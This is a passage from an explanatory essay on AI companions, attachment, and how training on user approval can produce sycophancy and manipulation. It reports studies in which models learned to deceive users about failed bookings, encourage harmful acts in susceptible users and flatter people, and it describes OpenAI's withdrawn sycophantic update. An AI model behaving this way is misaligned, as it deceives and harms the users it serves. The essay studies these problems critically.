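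Companies still decide which characters to promote and which replies to block. Joshi and colleagues accept that manipulative replies can emerge unintentionally, but argue that differences between platforms show that design choices matter. Flourish's score of zero supports their argument. Investigators would need a company's internal records to show intent, especially records of any tests in which the company compared farewells and kept the one that held people longest.

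## Does attachment to a machine work differently from trust in a person?

Some users of companion apps become attached to a character even though they know it is a program. Attachment means seeking another's company, turning to them for comfort and feeling distress at losing them. Whether this bond gives persuaders a new way to influence people depends on whether users become attached because the character is a machine or because it seems enough like a person.

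### Bonds with performers and programs

People had one-sided relationships long before chatbots. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term para-social relationship for the "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" on radio, television and film (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, trusts the anchor more than a stranger and may grieve when the anchor retires. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that the viewer's reactions can't reach the performer.

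Unlike a news anchor, a chatbot replies. One of the first chatbots was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes his account of a secretary who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

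Weizenbaum's story about his secretary doesn't show that a simple program could quickly cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as he concluded. She may have wanted privacy from her boss, as she would when writing in a diary, and if so, she may have confided in ELIZA because nobody was listening.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In their best-known experiment, a computer tutored people, tested them and then displayed a favourable rating of its own teaching. People rated the teaching higher when they answered on that same computer than when they used another computer or paper, as if to spare its feelings. Nass and colleagues (1996) also predicted that people would treat a computer as a teammate if they depended on it and shared a team identity with it.

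The politeness effect may have worn off. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that people were no more polite to the computer that had taught them. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new. *One size fits all?*, a study of how people treat robots, also discusses this idea. If that is right, attachment to chatbots could weaken as people get used to them, although a chatbot gives people far more to respond to than a 1990s computer did.

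### Liking fades while wanting grows

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made warmer and colder versions of one chatbot to see how people's feelings about it changed over a month (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim emotions and experiences, and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

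The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy. Some used a version that could draw on their earlier conversations.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was four points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones.

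Kirk and colleagues measured wanting partly by asking people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was six points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about two points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones, even though people felt less understood as the month went on. People who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more interested in finding AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

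Continuing to want something while enjoying it less can be a sign of dependence, as in gambling. But the increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and people often feel sad when a daily activity ends. When the study finished, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Some were probably just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once.

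In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Sorting people by whether each measure rose or fell will put some in this group by chance, so comparing warm and cold versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

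The second-warmest version had the strongest effect on attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was, in warmth, a little over halfway from the unaltered chatbot to the second-warmest version.

### Loneliness and dependence

The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied loneliness and dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint MIT and OpenAI project. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

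On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent longer on ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. The researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so some may have used it more because they were already becoming lonelier.

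In the trial, personal conversations with ChatGPT left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than conversations on topics of their own choice. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, so we can't learn much from the trial about someone who talks to an AI companion for hours every night.

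The trial's averages may also hide a small group of strongly attached users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support, in more than three million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given cue rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues were common, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues became more frequent for a small group and stayed level or declined for most people.

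Phang and colleagues also report that 2,539 people joined the four-week trial. More than 60% of them didn't complete it. Those who stayed may have liked ChatGPT more than those who left, or may have wanted the $100 payment.

Taking AI away from people is a better way to test whether it makes them lonely. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 625 active ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so attachment is unlikely to be the main explanation. People without an assistant may have asked a colleague for help and ended up chatting.

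The longer-term evidence on people who use companion apps is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start later confided in them more and used them more for companionship. People whose heavy use continued spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

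However, Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so people may have turned to the app because their social lives had shrunk, rather than seeing others less because of the app. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI.

### What happened when Replika changed

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide. The subscription feature had let users have sexual conversations with their companions. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after reports that children could see sexual content, and Replika also strengthened its age checks. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines how users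 reacted.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. After an update to the app in 2023, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Some users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The share of negative posts had not risen at the same time the year before, and it did not rise after another update later in 2023.

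Customers also get angry when a company spoils an ordinary product, so the researchers tried to separate disappointment from grief. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. Users expected to be about as disappointed over losing a favourite app as over losing their Replika (about 75 for each), but they expected to mourn Replika more than an app, a car or a brand. The average mourning scores were 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. In another survey, 101 users rated their Replika as closer than a close friend, but less close than a family member. Both surveys recruited people through Replika's online communities, so the results apply to devoted users.

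The company hadn't removed the feature to persuade anyone, but the episode shows how much power the company had. It changed many intimate relationships at once, which no human partner could do. A less scrupulous company could threaten to change a companion's personality unless the user paid more.

Attachment also made users resist. They filled the forums with complaints, and within seven weeks the company let anyone who had joined before February restore their old companion. Users may not accept a replacement, either. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which examines how users lost companions when Chinese regulation changed, cites research in which people doubted that a companion was still the same after a transfer. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), no platform has yet designed a way to end these relationships, even though some users report grief comparable to losing a person.

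### What could be new about the bond

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features that encourage attachment. Each feature also appears in at least one of the older categories. For example, pets are available and don't judge, and people can show empathy. Only AI companions have all seven, so any novelty would have to come from the combination.

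Someone can tell an AI companion about their debts without risking disapproval, as they could tell a dog, but the companion can also use that information in a sales pitch. A friend could recommend an investment too, but might disapprove of the debts or tell other people about them.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that reliance on AI for support can reinforce itself, because AI is always available and human support is less predictable. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with AI companions also have no natural end. But these are differences of degree, since a devoted partner can be available most of the time and human relationships can last for decades.

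A companion also has no needs of its own, so a user can talk about a bad day without having to ask about the companion's. But many companions simulate needs, which removes some of this advantage. People already look after one another and seek comfort from one another, and De Freitas argues that a companion's apparent distress makes users want to do both with it.

The evidence that an AI's perfect memory strengthens people's attachment to it is weak. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people noticed when the AI could use their earlier conversations, but this mostly made no difference to their attachment. Even without that access, the warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones. A month of short conversations may not be long enough for memory to matter much.

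One company can maintain millions of these bonds and change them all with a single update, though the bond may feel the same to each user however many customers the company has. Having one operator is a new way to deliver persuasion, because it affects how many people a persuader can reach and how well it can coordinate.

A companion can also influence people who know it isn't human, just as the news anchor could influence viewers who knew that the anchor had never met them. Disclosure can fail to prevent influence even when there is no bond. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the customers chose a sponsored book even when the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote certain products.

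People may confide more when no human is there to judge them, which is the best candidate for a new way AI could influence people. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt fairly comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100, and their comfort was only 2.5 points higher with the warm versions of the AI than with the cold ones. If people mainly confided in response to friendliness, the gap should have been wider. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people revealed more about themselves in text than to either of the more human-sounding voices, though typing is also more private than speaking aloud. Neither trial compared the AI with a human partner, so we don't know whether people would have told a sympathetic stranger just as much.

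### Older ways of being heard

People have long exploited the need to be heard. A groomer may persuade a lonely teenager that nobody else understands them, and a cult may surround a newcomer with affection. Marketers pay celebrities for endorsements partly because fans feel they know them. Paid companionship is perhaps the closest parallel to attachment to a machine, because the customer knows the attention costs money and may become attached anyway. Priests and telephone helplines also offer a listener who promises not to judge or gossip, so this advantage of a machine isn't entirely new.

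The bond also seems to depend partly on treating the machine as a person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on how they got on with friends and family. People also became more attached to Kirk and colleagues' warm versions, which were more humanlike than the cold ones.

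De Freitas cites two studies that compare chatbots with humans. In one, daily texting with a randomly chosen human reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have helped. In the other, a single conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger. Neither result suggests that chatbots provide something humans can't, but both studies measured loneliness rather than willingness to follow advice.

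The trials therefore suggest that AI companions appeal to an old wish for someone attentive and understanding, which they can satisfy at any hour. Unlike trust in a scammer, attachment to a machine can last when the user knows it is a machine, but people can also stay attached to a performer or a paid companion whose role they understand. An AI companion's constant attention can reasonably be called new in degree, though confiding in a machine because it can't judge could still prove to be new in kind.

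### Can the bond change what people buy or believe?

No published study appears to have tested whether attachment to an AI companion makes people more likely to buy what it recommends or adopt opinions it argues for. The woman who bought extra messages to make up with her companion shows that people can spend money on the relationship itself, but hers is a single case. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika users with lifetime subscriptions, which cost $299.99, felt closer to their companions than those who paid monthly or yearly. Feeling close may have led them to buy the lifetime subscription, or paying that much may have made them more willing to describe the relationship as close.

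The nearest evidence on beliefs comes from Kirk and colleagues. People who used a warm version of an AI for a month believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings than people who used a cold one, by 4.9 points out of 100, though most participants still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect, which suggests that repeated contact matters. But the warm versions also claimed to have emotions, so hearing those claims for a month could have changed people's minds without any attachment.

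To test the effect of the bond, researchers could have people talk for a month with either a chatbot or a partner they know is human, who would then recommend a product. Other people would get the same recommendation from a chatbot or person they had never talked to, which would show how much the month of conversation added to the recommendation's influence.

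## Can training produce manipulation that nobody designed?

An AI companion that begs its user to stay may be following a designer's instructions or playing the jealous character its user chose. It may also have learned to beg without anyone intending it, because the company's training rewarded replies that people liked or that kept them talking.

### How approval shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings influence a model during post-training. Developers have the model write several responses to a prompt. They score each response with reward signals, which can measure whether it is correct, safe or popular with users. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

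People can't score every response, so developers often train a reward model to predict which ones people would prefer. If raters slightly favour responses that agree with them, the reward model gives those responses slightly higher scores. This can produce sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice.

Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 (the numbers here are invented). Everyone rates a candid reply 4. A flattering reply averages 4.2 among 980 people but harms the other 20, perhaps by encouraging them to quit a job they can't afford to lose. If all 20 saw the harm at once and rated the reply 1, its overall average would still be 4.14. More probably, they would be delighted, rate it 5 and run out of money months later, which would make the average 4.22. Either way, the flattering reply is rated higher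 than the candid one, although it harms 2% of users.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a gap in scores changes a model's behaviour. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If every flattering reply earns the same reward, and every candid reply earns the same lower one, their formula simplifies to this:

New odds of flattery = old odds × e^(training strength × reward gap)

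Here e is about 2.718, and the training strength is how hard developers push for reward rather than keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If one reply in ten was flattering before training, the odds of flattery were 1 to 9. A gap of 0.22 and a strength of 5 triple those odds to 3 to 9, so a quarter of replies are flattering after training.

Training on time spent works the same way, with minutes in place of ratings. A reply that solves the user's problem may end the conversation, so it scores lower than one that leaves something unresolved. If De Freitas and colleagues had trained their companion Jessie on time spent, her hint that she had one more thing to say would have scored higher than the polite goodbye.

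### Harm aimed at the most susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then trained it over several rounds on ratings from other language models that played the users.

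| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about a technical error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after choosing the harmful option | Leave out the drawbacks |
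| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers had built the incentive into the simulated users, but they hadn't supplied the methods the model used, such as responding to a failed booking with "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

In another test, the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the others properly. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background information. Most of the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

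A hypothetical example shows why training would favour encouraging only susceptible users. Suppose they rate encouragement 5 and candid advice 2, while everyone else rates encouragement 1 and candid advice 4. If 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, candid advice for everyone averages 3.96 and encouragement for everyone averages 1.08. Encouraging only the 20 and giving everyone else candid advice earns the highest average, 4.02. The company would see its average rating rise by only 0.06 over candid advice for everyone.

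The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, and missed it completely when only 2% of users were susceptible.

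The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic, and a real traveller would eventually notice the missing ticket. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible users if their ratings reward it, but it doesn't show how many real people rate chatbots that way. The effect appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

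The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user, and often described manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence that the model intended anything.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

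OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

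The update had passed the tests OpenAI used to approve releases, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check on the update, since it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

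As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, ordinary tests missed a change that users' approval had probably encouraged. But OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out susceptible people, and the flattery was easy to spot once all users had the model. The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

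### Ratings from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

Some of the flagged replies confirmed users' stories of persecution. Others contained complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent them and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

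In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic's developers could use to encourage helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on these user ratings or reward model scores could therefore reinforce some of this behaviour. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and someone who asks for a ready-made message will naturally be pleased to get one. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

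### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the gaps behind this figure are in percentage points. On everyday advice questions, people affirmed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time and the models about 87%, more than twice as often. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 to 55 points depending on the model.

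The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had picked disputes in which forum users judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. When users described actions that were harmful, deceptive or illegal, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the actions 47% of the time.

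In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who got the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

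Cheng and colleagues compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. They considered neutral replies, but readers often took those as approval. Some participants may have been right about their quarrel. The study also measured what participants intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised.

Another experiment comes close to the test for a new lever set out at the start. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same AI-written replies to an imagined quarrel, and told some that a person had written them. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much replies that agreed with them changed their view of who was right or their willingness to make amends, so the effect of flattery doesn't seem to depend on people believing it comes from a machine.

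Knowing about sycophancy may not help people notice it. Dan Jurafsky, who led the research, said in a summary from Stanford (2026) that people already know chatbots flatter them. But participants often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

### Sycophancy in newer models

Companies can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Software found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they didn't.

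The difference between the 9% and Cheng and colleagues' figures doesn't show that models have improved. Many of the ordinary requests Anthropic studied gave Claude little reason to disagree, while Cheng and colleagues included many cases where agreement was clearly wrong.

Anthropic's comparison of its own models is more useful. The company created practice conversations that imitated how people push back and had another copy of Claude grade the responses against written principles. It then tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models differed in many other ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused all of the improvement. The company also relied on its own model for the grading.

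### How much do ratings explain?

If human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should appear when developers start training on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Just before preference training, the models' scores on tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% of their scores just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

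In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose most during a later stage of training, when developers rewarded answers that software could check. Sycophancy can therefore grow even when training does not reward human approval. But human approval may have influenced the earlier stages indirectly, because larger models had written a sizeable share of the example conversations, and developers had already trained those models on people's preferences.

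The answer also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Even before post-training, the models' answers shifted when the question included a wrong claim, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But the models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected until they were post-trained, and every post-trained version did this more than the model it came from. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave way even before post-training, but their simulated users backed their objections with arguments and citations.

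People's preferences for agreement are also weaker than the usual explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest when agreeing was appropriate.

Optimising for approval can even make a model more honest. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models questions that contained a user's false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher scores on average to replies that agreed with the user. The researchers then generated many replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, which increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Ratings can therefore amplify sycophancy without being its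 only source, and how much they amplify it depends on what people are rating.

### Scam scripts, A/B tests and training

Human persuaders also keep whatever works, and they don't need to know why it works. A scam manager can revise a script after seeing which version brings in more money. The owner of a shopping site can run an A/B test, which shows different visitors different versions of a page, and keep the version that sells more.

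People can also learn to manipulate without deciding to. A waiter who gets bigger tips when he compliments customers may start complimenting everyone, and may think of himself as friendly. Training differs in how it searches for tactics and how precisely it can apply them.

Training can make a manipulative reply more common without anyone having read it, because the model writes the alternatives and software can choose among them. In an ordinary A/B test, a person writes both versions and could refuse to publish either. Williams and colleagues point out that recommendation algorithms already search automatically for whatever holds each user's attention. But those algorithms mostly choose from existing posts and videos, while a language model can write something new for the person it is talking to.

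The winning page in a simple A/B test goes to every visitor, including those it harms, but a trained model can treat each user differently, as the therapy chatbot did. A skilled swindler also adapts to each person but has time for only a few, and a written script adapts badly. Even models that weren't trained to exploit users may adjust to them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

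A scam manager knows the script is meant to cheat people, whereas OpenAI's staff thought they were improving the product, and the company's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. An investigator who looked for a plan to flatter users might find only a list of reward signals and some encouraging test results. The company's intentions are a poor guide to what the model has learned, though it is still responsible for choosing the signals and deciding what to test.

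### A new source of tactics

Training is therefore a new source of manipulative tactics, because it can produce ones that no person chose. But none of the behaviour found so far seems to depend on a new way of influencing people. Flattery works by making people like the flatterer. A false booking confirmation is an ordinary lie, and the remark about New York's weather plays on a traveller's doubts. Leaving out the drawbacks of a risky choice is a way of presenting information selectively, which the bookselling chatbots also did.

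This evidence against a new persuasion tactic is weaker than it seems, because researchers mostly use software to check transcripts for a list of behaviours, and a tactic that nobody has named wouldn't be on the list. The unexplained part of the reward model's success in the UK political experiments could come from such a tactic, or simply from clearer writing.

Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests why training would find familiar tactics first. In the formula, training multiplies the chance of replies the model might already have written, and a model that learned from human text starts with human ways of persuading. A reply that was almost impossible at the start stays rare unless its reward is very high or the training is very strong. Repeated rounds could take a model further from its starting point, especially if the reward depended on how a person behaved over a long conversation.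 Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful than training over fewer steps had.

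## What protects people if the tactics are old, and what if they are new?

Each defence against fraud relies on some assumption about how the fraud works. Looking for bad spelling is less useful now that AI has greatly improved fraudsters' spelling. Hanging up and ringing the bank's real number still helps, because AI hasn't enabled fraudsters to answer calls to that number.

### Spotting a scam or interrupting it

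An opinion piece in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, argues that generative AI has made looking for spelling mistakes an unreliable defence against scams. Clumsy writing still gives some scams away, but good writing no longer suggests that a message is genuine. People who learned to look for mistakes may even find a flawless message reassuring.

The piece recommends three steps instead: stop when a conversation creates urgency, fear or secrecy; leave the call or chat; and check the story through a source you already trust. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam advice service, tells people to ring an organisation on a number they find themselves and relatives on their real number. This works against a cloned voice even when the listener can't tell it is fake.

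Ringing back is more reliable than watching for pressure, because a fraudster can stop applying pressure. In the example from Information Age, the target says they will ring the bank, and the caller answers, "That is exactly what you should do." A second "fraud specialist" then joins the call and seems to confirm the story. Someone watching only for urgency might relax at this point, but ringing the bank would still protect them.

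Ringing back doesn't help much in a romance scam, where the only number the victim has is the scammer's. Scamwatch advises people never to send money to someone they have met only online, however long they have been talking. This rule is hard to follow for someone in love, but it works equally well against a human scammer and an AI because it doesn't depend on judging whether the affection is sincere.

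### Training people to recognise phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

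The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. A fraudster who uses AI to write a more tempting email could easily cancel out the training's benefit.

The effect was small partly because few people took the lessons. Only people who clicked saw one, about 10% of staff in a typical simulation. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

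Ho and colleagues also describe two studies by Lain and colleagues. In one, similar training over 15 months didn't help 14,000 employees at another company and may have made them slightly worse at avoiding phishing. In the other, smaller study, training worked no better than an email warning people about the consequences of clicking again. This suggests that any benefit comes mainly from reminding people that phishing exists.

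These studies tested whether people could recognise a bad email. They did not measure how many people would follow a simpler rule, such as ringing back before they pay, or how much money the rule would save.

### Delaying and refunding payments

A bank can delay a suspicious payment even if the customer has noticed nothing. The delay works whether the fraudster used fear, affection or a cloned voice, because all of these frauds depend on a payment. In October 2024, Britain gave banks up to 72 extra hours to investigate suspicious payments. It also began requiring them to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim.

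Payment delays should work best against frauds that depend on haste. A caller who claims he can hold an item for only ten minutes has little chance if the payment can't go through for three days. The same delay may not change the mind of someone who has spent two months falling in love with a scammer, but it gives the bank time to ask questions.

Even a modest effect could matter, because many AI-written frauds would have small profit margins. In the earlier example with invented numbers, software made it profitable to email 1,000 people. The fraud cost $550 and brought in $750, from payments averaging $150. If delays stopped a third of those payments, it would bring in $500 and lose $50.

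Refunds reduce the damage to victims after a fraud and give banks a reason to prevent the next one. But people who expect a refund may take less care, and payment delays also hold up honest payments. The British refund rule covers only transfers between British accounts, so someone who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake trading platform may get nothing back.

### Asking a chatbot for a second opinion

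People can also paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam. This only helps if they already suspect something and the message contains some sign of the fraud. A text that threatens arrest unless the reader buys gift cards has plenty of signs, but messages from the early weeks of a romance scam may not have any, which is partly why the content filters described earlier missed them.

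Sycophancy could also make a chatbot's advice less reliable. Someone who asks whether a new partner is genuine usually hopes to hear yes, and relationships are one of the subjects on which Anthropic found Claude most sycophantic. A chatbot also can't establish who sent a message, so its most useful answer may be to tell people to ring the number on the back of their bank card, however convincing the message looks.

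### Why these defences suit companions poorly

Most of these defences assume an impostor, a stranger or a large payment. An AI companion may involve none of them.

| Defence | What it relies on | What happens with a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for mistakes | Poor writing by an impostor | The user already knows it is a machine |
| Ringing a known number | A genuine person or firm to ask | The companion is what the app says it is |
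| Never paying someone met only online | A stranger who asks for money | The user chose to buy the company |
| Delaying a payment | One large transfer | The user makes small, regular payments |
| Refunding a victim | A false story behind the payment | The user received the conversations |

Asking a friend or relative for an opinion still makes sense, but it may be harder if the companion has suggested that the user's family doesn't understand them, or if the user doesn't want to admit to the relationship. Taking a break also makes sense, but the manipulative farewells come just when the user tries to take one.

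### Fraud law and the EU AI Act

Fraud laws generally apply only when someone deceives another person for gain. A fraudster who lies to get someone's savings breaks these laws whether he writes the messages himself or has a chatbot do it. The laws are much harder to apply to an AI companion app that sends pleading messages to keep a paying subscriber from leaving, because the subscriber knows the companion is software and gets the service they paid for.

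The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. The European Commission explained in guidelines that same month that a manipulative system is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

- A company or person puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
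- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes many cases. Even the most effective farewell in the experiment with Jessie took up less than a minute and a half of people's time on average, which is hardly a significant harm. Under the guidelines, short-term, reversible effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently", so the same farewell every night for a year might qualify as significant harm. One of their examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour.

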